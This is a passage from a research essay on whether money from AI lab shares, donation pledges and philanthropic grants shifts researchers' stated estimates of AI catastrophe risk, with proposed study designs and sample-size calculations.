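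Employees choose whether to sell their shares, and those who have become worried about the company may sell first. Comparing sellers with holders would then confuse the effect of owning shares with the reason for selling them. It would be safer to compare everyone whose shares became saleable with everyone whose shares did not, whether or not they sold. This comparison also would not depend on trading records, which ordinary employees, unlike directors and senior officers, do not have to publish.

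### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Nolan values the company at about $1.76 trillion at that close and says its value later fell closer to $1 trillion.

Those two values exaggerate the fall because they count different shares. The first implies about 18 billion shares, including those that employees and others have yet to receive. The second matches the $999.5 billion that *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gives for the low point of 24 November, when the price touched $75.61. That implies about 13 billion shares, the number already issued. With all 18 billion shares counted, the company was still worth about $1.37 trillion at its low. An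 employee's holding had lost 22% of its first-day value, not the 43% that the headline figures suggest.

The price soon recovered. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported it at $122.14 on 3 December, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion. Coding the listing as a single gain in November would therefore misdate much of the change in employees' wealth.

They would also miss most of the gain, which came earlier. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about a quarter of its value at the listing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares that month. By November, staff had known for months that they were likely to become rich. On 18 November they learned only that the price was $83, a little above the advertised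 range of $70 to $78. At that price, 10,000 shares were worth $830,000, which was $90,000 more than at the middle of the range.

Price swings after the listing were much harder to foresee. They affected some employees far more than others, so a study could compare colleagues who saw the same news but held different numbers of shares. One way to write this is

Δ*y*ᵢₜ = Δ*r*ₜ + *β* × *S*ᵢ × Δ*P*ₜ + Δ*e*ᵢₜ

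where Δ*y*ᵢₜ is the change in person *i*'s risk claim in log-odds, Δ*r*ₜ is the change that all employees share, *S*ᵢ is how many shares the person holds and Δ*P*ₜ is the change in price. The coefficient *β* is the effect of each extra dollar of paper wealth, and Δ*e*ᵢₜ is noise.

Suppose each extra million dollars lowers a risk claim by 0.1 in log-odds. Between the close on 24 November and 3 December, the share price rose by $40.23. An employee with 50,000 shares gained about $2 million, so a claim of 20% should fall to about 17%. An employee with 1,000 shares gained about $40,000, so their claim should not noticeably change. If labs profit from alarm, *β* could be positive instead.

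Holdings are private, so the study would have to estimate them from something like hiring date, since early employees usually own more. But early employees at Anthropic also came disproportionately from the AI safety community, and may react differently to news. An impressive new model can also raise both the value of Anthropic's shares and a reasonable person's estimate of the danger, so the employees with the most shares and the most knowledge might become more alarmed as their shares gained value.

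Price changes unrelated to AI's abilities would be better. Canelakes describes a promising candidate that failed. On 23 November the Nasdaq index rose about 6% when Nvidia, the chipmaker, reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive. The news had very little bearing on whether AI might cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic's shares fell 1.4% that day, so it did not make the employees richer.

The listing may also have changed what employees felt able to say. US securities law limits what a company and people acting for it may say while it sells shares, and afterwards a careless post can move the share price or give investors grounds to sue. An employee who went quiet in November might have been following legal advice. Great wealth could instead make staff more outspoken, because they would no longer need the salary. These effects could offset each other, so finding no average effect would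 not show that either was weak.

### Whether safety staff should hold shares

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a critic commenting on his post asked why he felt comfortable taking shares at all. Carlsmith's job was to help decide what values the company's AI should have, and the critic thought that, as a basic precaution, someone in that job should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. Ideally, the critic wanted influential safety staff to sell their other AI investments too, but considered shares in their own employer much worse because staff have more power over the company's value.

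An Anthropic employee who held shares said in a discussion that the shares barely affected their decisions. The employee reported not noticing any influence from them when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Another participant objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, and admitted to being biased by friends, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know, but still thought the share price contributed only a tiny fraction of the bias.

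Neither side could settle this by introspection. The critic also worries more about decisions than public claims. Safety staff could keep saying that AI might kill everyone while giving a model the benefit of the doubt in an internal review, and a study of their public statements would miss that leniency. Records of internal reviews would be better evidence, because a lab could use them to check whether reviewers with more shares were more likely to approve the same model. But few labs would want to publish the result.

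Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and that it was worst among leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He thought refusing equity would remove much of it, although a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But he did not want to turn down so much money casually. He hoped to donate some of it, and his personal reasons included security, helping his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose value.

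The conflict exists before the shares vest, even though his acceptance is provisional. As he pointed out, he would already have an interest in shares he expected to receive later.

Participants also disagreed about how owning shares affects a speaker's credibility. One suggested that a warning is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Another replied that this works poorly with the public, because many people believe that talk of extinction is good for AI companies, and so can't tell whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest. It might work better inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a costly precaution will lower the value of everyone's shares, including the employee's own.

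Anthropic has adopted the critic's principle at the top of its own structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect a majority of the board and is intended to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust votes through special shares that have no economic value. But trustees seldom do the technical work, so they depend on assessments by employees who own shares.

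Carlsmith considered several wider rules, such as paying all of a lab's staff in cash, or only those who work on safety. He feared that if a lab removed its safety staff's shares without replacing them, researchers who cared about both safety and money would choose to make AI more capable instead. Paying them the same total in cash would avoid that problem and allow an unusually good test. If a lab switched its safety teams from shares to cash one at a time, in random order, any difference between the teams' claims would show the effect of equity, because pay, colleagues and duties would stay nearly the same.

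### What a donation pledge changes

Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company matches share pledges 3:1 for longer-serving employees and 1:1 for newer ones. According to an employee commenting on Carlsmith's post, the 3:1 match covers up to half of a person's equity and the 1:1 match up to a quarter.

An employee who will give shares away might seem to have less reason to care what they are worth. With a match, this depends on how much the employee cares about the charities. Take somebody with 1,000 shares and no pledge, who loses $10,000 when the price falls by $10. If they pledge 500 shares and the company adds 1,500, the same fall costs them $5,000 and costs the charities $20,000. Let *w* be the value the employee places on a dollar for the charities compared with a dollar of their own. Their interest in preventing the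 fall is now

$5,000 + *w* × $20,000,

which is larger than the original $10,000 whenever *w* is above one quarter. An employee who values the two equally has two and a half times as much reason to protect the price as before. For a newer employee who pledges 250 shares and receives a match of 250, the figure to beat is one half.

Pledging shares to charity weakens a selfish motive but can strengthen an altruistic one, at least for people who would otherwise have kept the shares. The stronger altruistic motive fits the bias that Shaya Zarkesh described after leaving Anthropic. If the charities work on AI safety, an employee could sincerely think that criticising Anthropic would make the world less safe.

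The drop from a three-to-one to a one-to-one match might offer a natural comparison. Employees hired just before and just after the change may have similar views and colleagues, but their donations depend on the share price to very different degrees. They would also have joined at different valuations, so their personal stakes would differ somewhat.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The remaining 20% is worth $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, so even founders who keep their word will have a large personal interest in the company. As Canelakes notes, Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can see how much their shares are worth before deciding whether to give them away. The employee in the online discussion had pledged only half to charity, but that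 pledge was legally binding.

### Holden Karnofsky's disclosure

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. While at Open Philanthropy, he disclosed in his essays that she held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A study that classified people by employer would have recorded him as dependent on philanthropic money, although his household could also make a great deal of money from the two labs.

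He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He was no longer much involved in grants and wanted to make that clear, especially because of his marriage. He expected to stay on Open Philanthropy's board, at least at first. The move reduced his power over grants but did not change his household's shares.

In 2024 he advocated a system in which AI developers watch for early signs of dangerous abilities and commit in advance to either have protections ready or pause. According to Transformer, he later joined Anthropic and led the February 2026 revision that removed the commitment to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models.

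Critics of lab money could cite this as a shift towards his financial interest. But his wife already owned shares when he supported commitments to pause, so the interest alone did not prevent him from holding that view. By 2026 the shares were worth far more, he had a new employer, and he had seen how rival labs behaved. He has also given a reason that does not depend on money. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked when he would stop development, he said that in unclear cases it depended on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would laugh at the company and carry on. We can't tell from his record which of these influences mattered most.

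His case shows why a study needs data on household finances as well as employers. Few people disclose a spouse's shares, and those who don't may seem suitable for a comparison group.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The sudden loss of FTX money in November 2022 is the closest this field has to a true natural experiment. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, had opened that February. By mid-year it had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for work on AI, pandemics and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not keep many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

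Hardly any grantees saw the collapse coming, so few could have adjusted to it beforehand. Because the fund had not picked its grantees at random, a study could compare those still waiting for their money with those the fund had already paid.

There seems to be no public count of how many AI safety researchers lost money. The fund's list of grants is a poor substitute, because some recipients had received the full amount, others part of it, and some only a promise. A researcher who had received $150,000 of a promised $200,000 lost a quarter of the grant, while one still awaiting a first payment lost all of it. Researchers who had been paid could also lose money. Transformer notes that grants were clawed back after the collapse, because the money might belong to FTX's cheated customers. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit, decided to return $1.25 million. Because that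 loss was partly the center's choice, it should not count as one the collapse imposed.

Within a week of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on the long-term risks it cared about. Public records do not show how long each of them waited for new money or how many gave up. No one appears to have published a comparison of the grantees' risk claims before and after the collapse.

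Such a comparison would have to account for OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, because many people changed their minds about AI in the following months. Suppose that researchers who lost FTX grants raised their risk estimates from 20% to 24% over the next year, while similar researchers with other funders went from 20% to 28%. The first group became more alarmed, but its increase was 0.21 smaller in log-odds. The first group's estimates alone would not show that losing a grant had gone with a smaller increase than expected.

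Losing a philanthropic grant should make a researcher calmer about AI if such grants reward alarm and the researcher stops seeking them. Somebody who lost an FTX grant and applied to Open Philanthropy still had that incentive, because they were trying to impress another funder that considered AI dangerous, perhaps more anxiously than before. Finding no change in their views would therefore be weak evidence that grants have no influence. People who left for universities or ordinary companies did lose the incentive, but they chose to leave, and those who were already losing interest in AI risk may have been the most likely to go.

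The scandal also embarrassed effective altruists, and some grantees may have stopped talking about extinction to distance themselves from the movement. Comparing grantees with researchers who shared that embarrassment but never received FTX money would help separate the effect of the embarrassment from the effect of the financial loss.

Two prize contests are some evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that these funders pay only for alarm. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its forecasts about AI, in either direction. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest. One of its two first prizes in 2023 went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon, and the other went to a critique of an argument that AI's abilities would suddenly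 outrun its alignment. Still, researchers apply for ordinary grants far more often than for such prizes, and a funder can reward a few sceptical essays while giving most of its money to people who work on the danger.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

Grant decisions could provide natural experiments without a disaster. When a funder scores applications and funds everything above a cutoff, chance decides many borderline cases, as it does for conference papers. Researchers could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design.

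*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff in a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. Over the next eight years, those just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research money as those just below, a difference of about €180,000. The gap arose partly because those who had narrowly missed out applied for fewer grants later.

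For AI risk claims, the basic equation would be

Δ*y*ᵢ = *α* + *τD*ᵢ + *β*(*s*ᵢ − *c*) + *e*ᵢ

Here Δ*y*ᵢ is the change in an applicant's claim from before the application to a year after the decision, *s*ᵢ is the score, *c* is the cutoff, and *D*ᵢ is 1 for applicants who reach the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The *β* term lets this change vary gradually with the score, as it might if stronger applicants follow the news more closely. The coefficient *τ* is the jump at the cutoff, which a gradual difference between applicants cannot explain.

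Everyone in this comparison wanted the grant, so if applicants exaggerate the danger of AI to impress a funder, those on both sides of the cutoff will have done so before the decision. The design therefore measures the effect of receiving a grant and is little help in measuring the effect of hoping for one. It also doesn't apply to famous researchers whom a funder would support whatever they wrote, because they are far above the cutoff.

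Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, so the jump at the cutoff understates the effect of having a grant. An instrumental-variables estimate, as with OpenAI's disbanded teams, would correct for that. Bol and colleagues' result suggests that the funding gap between the two groups could grow for years, in which case the study would measure the effect of many grants over a career rather than the effect of one.

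Rejection can also drive people out of the field. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that young scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to disappear permanently from its system, although those who persisted did better on average than the narrow winners. Rejected AI safety applicants who give up may never mention the subject again. If the least worried give up first, those who remain will be more worried than rejected applicants as a whole, and a study that used only their claims could wrongly suggest that grants make people calmer.

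The design also requires that grantmakers not raise the scores of applicants they like to get them over the cutoff. If they do this for the most alarmed applicants, the design fails. Researchers can check whether suspiciously many scores fall just above the cutoff, and whether applicants just above and just below it made similar claims before they applied.

### What funders publish

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has a public database of grants that gives the recipient, amount, date and cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of the organisations it recommends and the amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, has named most of its recipients and often explained why it funded them.

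These records are good enough to date the start of many grants, but a cutoff study also needs data on rejected applicants and scores for applicants on both sides of the cutoff. Funders usually keep rejected applicants confidential because a public rejection could harm someone's career. The Long-Term Future Fund has described scoring applications against a threshold, but other grantmakers rely more on discussion and negotiation, so there may be no single score to use.

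A funder could protect applicants' privacy by giving their names and scores to an independent researcher who would publish only averages. For now, outsiders can compare grantees with researchers who never received a grant, but they can't tell which of those researchers applied.

Most grants also go to organisations, so a record that a nonprofit received $5 million does not show whose salary it paid, or whether a particular researcher would have lost a job without it. Researchers are most exposed to a funder's opinions when their employer has only one large donor, and the databases can help to identify those employers.

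### Anthropic staff as donors to safety research

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, both took part in Anthropic's first large investment round, which Tallinn led in 2021. Money from AI labs and money from philanthropy could soon become much harder to tell apart. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

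Canelakes cites an estimate that Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at a share price of $95. Much of that will go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health and animal welfare. But if 5% went to AI safety, that would be $3.8 billion, more than half of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

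Transformer, itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, sets out the argument that these donors will shape the field. They are likely to support alignment research, tests of dangerous abilities and practical rules for labs, all of which can make Anthropic look responsible. They are less likely to fund groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the work that made them rich. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

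Funding can shift the average published opinion towards donors' views even if no researcher changes their mind. If donors give to projects they sincerely find promising, researchers who share their outlook will be able to hire staff and publish, while others look for different work. A within-person comparison can't detect this effect, because the funding changes who publishes.

There are also reasons to expect some variety. Coefficient Giving has said that it holds too large a share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given just over $400,000 to four political candidates, including supporters of AI safety laws. The company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards. These donations do not fit the idea that money from AI labs always goes to opponents of regulation, though a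 critic may answer that rules can protect an established lab from new rivals.

The conflict is most direct for organisations that check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from lab employees at several other safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety.

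A study of risk claims should put donors who hold Anthropic shares in a separate category, because they might reward alarm about AI in general and about OpenAI but prefer not to read that Anthropic is reckless. As with the stock analysts, researchers could count a grantee's criticisms of each lab before and after the money arrives. If only criticism of Anthropic declined, the main rival explanation would be that Anthropic's conduct had improved. Comparing these grantees with those funded by other donors would help to rule that out.

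The donors may be hard to identify. Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which let a person recommend grants over many years. These funds can keep the donor's name private, so a grant paid for with Anthropic shares might look the same as one funded by other wealth.

Anthropic will also give money directly, through a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. It has put 5% of its shares into the fund, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first trigger is near $124.50. On 4 December the shares reached $124.17 before falling back the same morning, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. The 33-cent shortfall had nothing to do with any researcher's opinions, so a trigger of this kind could one day change funding fairly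 arbitrarily. The company has not yet said when the fund will distribute money or exactly how it will measure the milestones.

Grantees can change what they say before the money arrives. People in effective altruism were discussing the coming donations by December 2025, so any baseline should predate that. The public record so far shows little sign of a general softening. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before it listed, as the donations drew closer. Steven Adler said that many researchers he knows consider it the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its offices on the first day of trading. However, such outspoken critics may never have expected a grant from Anthropic's staff. Better evidence would come from people who have criticised the company before and run organisations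 that could plausibly receive one.

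## Whether the data are sufficient

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows the same people's claims about AI risk across a change of job or funding. Researchers could try to build one from existing public statements, but the public record seems to contain far too few movers with comparable claims.

### Studies that asked the same people twice

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest published comparison, though it concerns a talk rather than a job change. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject,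 60% raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

If colleagues change a new lab employee's mind through conversation, newcomers to the subject might likewise shift more than veterans. But the study included only ten experts and had no comparison group. Some participants may also have raised their answers to please the speaker. Soares, who leads an institute that warns about AI, was both the speaker and an author, so he had an interest in finding that the talk worked.

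Researchers can be hard to reach again. About three years after a 2016 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered it. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. As a group, those 49 first gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062, and later by 2076. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant in so small a group.

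Vael Gates got a much higher reply rate after interviewing 97 AI researchers in person or by call about the risks of advanced AI. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that Gates later contacted 86 of them again and 82 replied. Shermohammed reports that 51% described a lasting effect on their beliefs five or six months later. That figure relies on people's memory of how they had changed, but the reply rate suggests that researchers are more willing to answer someone they have already spoken to.

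### The smallest effect a study could detect

Suppose a study compares the average change in log-odds among movers with the average change among stayers. The smallest true effect it would have a good chance of detecting is

2.8 × *s* × √(1/movers + 1/stayers)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of individual changes, which measures how much people's changes differ. The square root gets smaller as the groups grow because individual differences average out. Multiplying *s* by the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the study's estimate and the truth.

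The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens one time in 20 when there is no effect. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would miss it. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of studies would detect it, which statisticians call 80% power.

The table assumes that *s* is 1 log-odds unit and that people start from an estimate of 10%.

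| Movers | Stayers | Smallest detectable effect in log-odds | Equivalent fall from 10% | Equivalent rise from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1.33 | To 3% | To 30% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.99 | To 4% | To 23% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.77 | To 5% | To 19% |
| 75 | 75 | 0.46 | To 6.6% | To 15% |
| 390 | 390 | 0.20 | To 8.3% | To 12% |

A study of 20 movers and 40 stayers could therefore detect the effect of a new job if it halved or nearly doubled people's risk estimates, but would probably miss smaller effects. Adding more stayers would help only a little. With 20 movers and an unlimited number of stayers, the smallest detectable effect would still be 0.63.

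Nobody has measured *s* for this purpose, but two surveys suggest that 1 is reasonable. Kestin and Soares had 89 people choose among seven probability ranges, and 35 changed their answer. Even if each of the 35 had moved only one range near the middle of the scale, *s* would be about 0.5 after one evening, and people have much more time to diverge over a year or two.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of the same experts, provides evidence over a longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and expert forecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On the rating scale, credit cards rank at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the changes followed a bell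 curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 points, more than four times the experts' average rise of 0.20. Points on this scale don't convert to log-odds, but individual changes can clearly be much larger than the shared change.

If *s* were only 0.5, the study with 20 movers and 40 stayers could detect an effect of 0.38, and every target in the table would need a quarter as many people.

### Vague claims, missing claims and exaggerated results

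Vague claims make *s* larger. Suppose coders treat "a serious chance" as anything from 5% to 50%, a range almost 3 log-odds units wide. If a person's real estimate is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.85. If the claims before and after a move are both this vague, *s* rises from 1 to about 1.56, and the study needs 2.4 times as many people to detect the same change. It would need fewer if each person used the phrase consistently. With 20 movers and 40 stayers, the smallest changes from 10% that it could detect are a fall to about 3% and a rise to about 27%.

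Precise numbers can also be noisy. The research project AI Impacts has compiled risk estimates, and it notes that many of the people on its list said their probability varied from day to day or was a very rough guess.

Missing claims increase the required sample further. If only one mover in four has spoken about the risk both before and after the move, a study needs about 1,560 movers to find 390 it can use. If their claims are also vague, it needs about 3,800. Jurowetzki and colleagues found only 4,751 people who switched from academia to industry of any kind. A larger sample also won't correct the bias that arises when movers who stay silent hold different views from those who speak.

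The formula assumes that people's views change independently, but people who join the same lab hear the same news and talk to each other. If the changes in view among 20 recruits to one lab had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as seven unconnected people.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose that joining a lab lowers researchers' risk estimates by 0.2. A study of 20 movers and 40 stayers would get a significant result only about 11% of the time, because its estimate would have to be at least 0.54, more than two and a half times the true effect. If researchers ran many of these studies and published only the significant ones, readers would think that lab money had far more influence than it does. The same would happen with studies of grants.

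### How many movers have comparable claims

The table lists ten well-known movers who made a dated statement or took a public position about AI both before and after a move.

| Person and move | Before | After | Why the two don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic | Discussed the danger of superintelligence (2013) | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (2025) | No number before |
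| Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI to Mechanize | Opposed an indefinite pause (2023) | Denied that extinction is nearly certain (2025) | Different questions |
| Joe Carlsmith, Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | Above 10% by 2070, from misaligned AI (2022) | "Double-digit" chance that AI destroys humanity's future (2025) | Different outcome and time horizon |
| Paul Christiano, joined OpenAI's board | 10% to 20% chance of a takeover that kills many or most humans (2023) | Expects permanent loss of control if superintelligence comes without better alignment (2026) | Second claim is conditional |
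| Geoffrey Hinton, left Google | Extinction "not inconceivable" (2023) | 10% to 20% within 30 years (2024) | No number before |
| Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic | Labs should commit to pausing if protections aren't ready (2024) | Led the removal of Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally (2026) | Policy positions, not risk estimates |
| Yann LeCun, Meta to his own company | Threat to humanity is "complete B.S." (2024) | His company promises controllable, safe systems | Second claim is about a product |
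| Jan Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic | 10% to 90% (2023) | Signed a letter on slowing AI (2026) | No number after |
| John Schulman, OpenAI to Anthropic and then Thinking Machines | Signed a statement on extinction risk (2023) | Signed a letter on slowing AI (2026) | Different texts |
| Dawn Song, university to Meta | Signed a statement on extinction risk (2023) | Signed a letter on slowing AI (2026) | Different texts |

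Only Carlsmith gave a figure both times, and both figures predate his work at Anthropic. The well-known statements by Steven Adler, Joe Benton, Jacob Coxon, Mrinank Sharma and Shaya Zarkesh all date from their departures or later. Daniel Kokotajlo is a more promising case. He put the risk at 70% to 80% in April 2025, a year after leaving OpenAI, and he often wrote on public forums before he left, so an archive search might find an earlier estimate to compare.

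These 16 people provide no well-matched pairs, or possibly one. A thorough search of old posts and recordings would probably find some among less famous researchers. Five or ten seems plausible, though that is a guess, and 20 would be surprising. Most movers have said much less in public than these 16. A study would also have to divide its pairs among people who joined labs, left labs, gained grants and lost grants.

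### Lists, interviews and employment histories

Compiled lists of published probabilities usually give one figure per person, so they seldom show whether anyone's estimate changed. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that the time horizon is often missing and that people use different definitions. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) PauseAI is a campaign group, so researchers should check how it selected people as carefully as they would check a lab's selection.

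Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest. It leaves out ordinary employees with shares and researchers who depend on grants from donors worried about AI risk. A study of money's influence would need to record all these interests.

Lists work best as an index to the original statements. A coder can follow each link and record what the person said, when, and in answer to what question. Podcasts and interviews often include the reasoning and conditions that a list leaves out. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises expert interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, which could provide a baseline for any interviewee who has since changed jobs. But podcast hosts rarely ask a guest the same question twice, and guests choose which invitations to accept.

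Online CVs and the affiliations on published papers can date most job changes to within a few months. They do not show when someone applied for the job, decided to leave or received shares, and they rarely name the donor behind a nonprofit salary. They are therefore useful for finding researchers who changed jobs, but they make it hard to tell whether a researcher's views shifted in anticipation of a move.

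### Signatures on open letters

Open letters avoid several of these problems because everyone responds to the same words at about the same time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from lab employees, also lists signatories' names, often with job titles and employers.

People signed the letter on different days. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the total on 28 July. The letter's site soon showed 1,171, and by September Nolan reported more than 1,300. Archived copies of the site could date each signature to within days or weeks, which is precise enough for a study of later departures.

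The measure is coarse, however, because a signature is a yes or a no. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% could sign as readily as someone at 60%, since signatories ask only for the ability to slow down. They include Amodei and other lab leaders, so signing did not require staff to defy their employer. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious or been on holiday. The site also carries 76 personal comments, which reveal more. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for instance, wrote that we must slow the race "to survive". But only about 6% of those who had signed by then left a comment.

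Signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, provide a different kind of baseline. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. A lab employee who signed it opposed their employer's business much more directly than one who signed the July letter. People could consistently sign one and not the other, so a study can't treat the two signatures as repeated answers to one question.

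Researchers could still ask the July signatories privately, a year later, whether they would sign the same text again. If 90% of those who stayed at their labs said yes, compared with 80% of those who left, detecting the difference would take about 196 people in each group. If 15% of the 1,300 signatories left their labs within a year, there would be 195 leavers, almost enough. But if signatories replied and could be matched at the rate Zhang and colleagues achieved, the sample would include only about 27 of those leavers.

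Such a follow-up would also miss many changes in signatories' views. A signatory whose risk estimate fell from 60% to 15% might still support the letter, and one who became more alarmed could only repeat their support. Because all the signatories already worked at AI companies, the letter provides a baseline for people who leave labs but not for university researchers who join them.

### Repeated expert surveys

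Most surveys of AI experts can't supply the missing baseline, a record of researchers' views before a job or funding change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) promised participants that it would collect no personal information, so no one can link their answers to a later move. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, but only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. It also used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and receive feedback on the group's answers to help them reconsider. The effect of that feedback would be hard to separate from the effect of a new job.

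LEAP comes much closer to what is needed. Its experts answer five or six forecasting questions a month and give written reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP had 339 experts by November 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

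The panel asks for each expert's main affiliation at enrolment but does not appear to update it monthly. Its funding record is even less suitable for a natural experiment. Murphy and colleagues count experts as affiliated with effective altruism if they or their employer have ever had funding ties to the movement, if they endorse it, or if they work on AI safety. The label therefore combines funding with the opinions that funding might have caused.

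Few panellists are likely to leave a frontier lab each year. Twenty of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If 15% of them changed employer each year, it would take nearly seven years to observe 20 departures. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded, while people tied to effective altruism made up 14% of the invited and 28% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues found that correcting for these differences barely changed their overall results, but the correction doesn't increase the number of lab employees available to follow.

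LEAP's early questions were mostly about AI's abilities and uses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May–June wave of questions about severe harm from AI. If LEAP repeated those questions and asked all panelists about changes of employer and funder, it could start to produce the right kind of data without recruiting a new panel. Open Philanthropy helped fund LEAP, so critics of philanthropic money would reasonably want access to the methods and some say in the questions.

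### A study that could work

A purpose-built study could survey roughly 1,000 researchers every three months, using the same short set of questions each time. The sample would include lab staff, academics, people on philanthropic grants and students who hope to enter the field. Respondents would estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by a fixed date. They would also say when they expect powerful AI to arrive, whether particular safeguards are adequate, and whether they support a slowdown.

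Some questions should be conditional. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to giving a single probability of doom because the danger depends on how society responds. The study could ask for one estimate if governments do little and another if they enforce a slowdown. Otherwise, a researcher whose overall estimate falls because a treaty looks more likely could seem less worried about the technology itself. It would also be worth piloting the questions, since LEAP had to drop one about AI in schools after many panellists misunderstood it.

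The study should also ask each person what probability they would be willing to state in public. Comparing this with their private answer would distinguish a change of mind from a change in candour, for both lab staff and grantees.

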